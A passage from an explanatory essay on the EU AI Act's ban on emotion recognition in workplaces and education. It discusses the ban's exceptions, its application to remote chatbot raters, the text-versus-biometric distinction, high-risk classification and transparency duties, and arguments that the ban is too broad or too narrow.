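Recital 44 of the Act gives the reasons for the ban. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings of these systems. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three standards to facial expressions in 2019. The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where an intrusive system could lead to unfavourable treatment.

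Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. An employer can't use them to monitor stress in general or to look for burnout and depression. It can measure anxiety or boredom only to prevent a specific danger, for example when someone is operating dangerous machinery. It can't use that data to judge the person's performance. Emotion recognition that helps an autistic employee falls within the medical exception.

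*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. It added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but left the ban on emotion recognition in place.

### What the ban means for paid raters

Suppose the woman who rates chatbot answers is a freelancer working from home in Spain. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering virtual workplaces, and as protecting contractors, volunteers, self-employed people and job applicants. If her client used a webcam to infer that she was angry and gave her ratings less weight, the ban would almost certainly apply.

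The Commission accepts some systems that pick up employees' emotions incidentally, such as cameras that watch a football crowd and also record the security staff. The client might argue that its system is similar because it was interested in the ratings, not the rater, but here the raters are the only people on camera. The Commission also allows emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results have no effect on the working relationship, but discarding a rater's ratings could easily affect her pay or her next contract.

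The client might also argue that the system is part of its research, because the Act exempts research and development on AI systems before they reach the market. That argument would be weak if the client routinely used a finished emotion classifier on its raters. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so a court could decide any of these arguments differently.

| What the software does with paid raters | Position under the AI Act |
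|---|---|
| Infers anger or boredom from the face or voice | Banned, apart from medical and safety uses |
| Infers mood from how someone types | Banned, with the same exceptions |
| Infers mood from what someone writes | Outside the ban, according to the Commission |
| Detects tiredness from the eyes | Outside the definition |
| Counts smiles without inferring an emotion | Outside the definition |

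So a company could use a camera to find tired raters without breaking this ban, as long as it didn't go on to infer that a tired rater was irritable. Data protection law would still apply. Software that predicts the quality of a rating directly from facial movements, without naming any emotion, is a harder case. The Commission says companies can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", but it doesn't discuss predictions of this kind.

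A court could reject the exemption for text. The article bans systems that "infer emotions" and doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's definition of emotion recognition.

Raters who get their work through an online platform have further protection under the EU's directive on platform work, which applies from December 2026, according to the Commission. The directive forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This rule isn't limited to biometric data, so where national law has put it into effect, it should also cover a system that infers a rater's mood from her written comments.

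The AI Act distinguishes between text and biometric data. In the students' phone recordings, the words predicted contentment much better than the sound of the voice did, so an employer who switched from voice analysis to transcripts might fall outside the ban and get more accurate readings. The distinction therefore makes more sense as protection against monitoring people's bodies than as a safeguard against inaccuracy, although an employee may find it just as intrusive if her employer analyses a message in which she tells a colleague how she feels.

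### What companies can do with users and customers

Outside work and education, companies can generally use emotion recognition, but the Act classes it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that reads players' excitement, anger or amusement from their faces to improve a video game. A company that read users' faces to improve a chatbot would be doing much the same. Under the draft, AI companions could also be high-risk if they are meant to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

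Developers of high-risk systems will have to meet further requirements, including human oversight. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments also made it easier for companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, which could help them find the errors that current audits miss.

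*Article 50* already requires a company that uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it by the time of their first exposure. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that this includes people whose recordings the company analyses later. The notice doesn't have to explain what the readings are for, so users might learn that a chatbot reads their faces but not that their smiles are used to train it. Even a short notice could make them exaggerate their expressions, as visitors did at the museum in Amsterdam.

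Illinois relies more on consent. Under its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, employers can use AI to analyse recorded interviews if they tell applicants beforehand, explain how the system works and get their agreement. This respects the choice of an applicant who doesn't mind the software. But someone who badly needs the job may feel unable to refuse, and the European ban is meant to address that imbalance of power.

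### Is the European ban too broad or too narrow?

Developers can fairly point out that people misread faces too. Nobody can show a call-centre supervisor 108,000 photographs to find out whether he sees more anger in Black employees, but developers can run that test on software, retrain it and test it again. This is a good argument for software whose makers run such tests and fix what they find. The makers of the art installation ran the tests but left the largest gap unchanged. A flawed classifier can also do more damage than one prejudiced supervisor, because many employers may use it.

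They could also object that the ban treats weak and strong uses of the technology alike. Averaging smiles over several hundred raters can work much better than judging one rater, but an employer who inferred each rater's enjoyment to calculate the average would still break the law. The European Commission similarly counts a system as emotion recognition if it reads individual faces at a concert to judge the mood of the crowd. The ban therefore prevents some research that could work, though an employer could get much of the same information by asking raters which answer they enjoyed.

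*In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) makes the opposite complaint. It calls the Act a "dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle" because the Act expresses serious doubts about the science but bans emotion recognition only in very limited cases. The best example is police use, where the Commission's draft classifies body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" as high-risk but does not ban them. Being wrongly flagged as aggressive by a police officer's camera could harm someone far more than a few discarded ratings would, and the audits suggest that such errors may fall more heavily on Black people.

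### If the readings were accurate

Better software would resolve many of these objections, but not all. Alexandra Prégent of Leiden University argued in 2026 that accurate emotion readers would cause their own harms. One example is Prégent's scenario of the surgeon removed from an operation. EUobserver also treats intrusion into "the personal space of the mind" as a problem separate from bias and poor accuracy.

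Many jobs depend on people being able to hide their feelings. A shop assistant can smile at a rude customer while despising him, and her employer still gets the politeness it pays for. If software could reliably detect her contempt, she would have to actually feel friendly or risk a bad report. A rater who disliked her employer or its chatbot would have the same problem, even if her ratings were fair.

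The European ban would still apply to software that measured emotions accurately, because Article 5(1)(f) makes no exception for accurate systems. Accuracy would remove only one of the two reasons Recital 44 gives for the ban, the weak science. The other, the imbalance of power, would probably get worse, since an employer could learn things its workers had chosen not to tell it.
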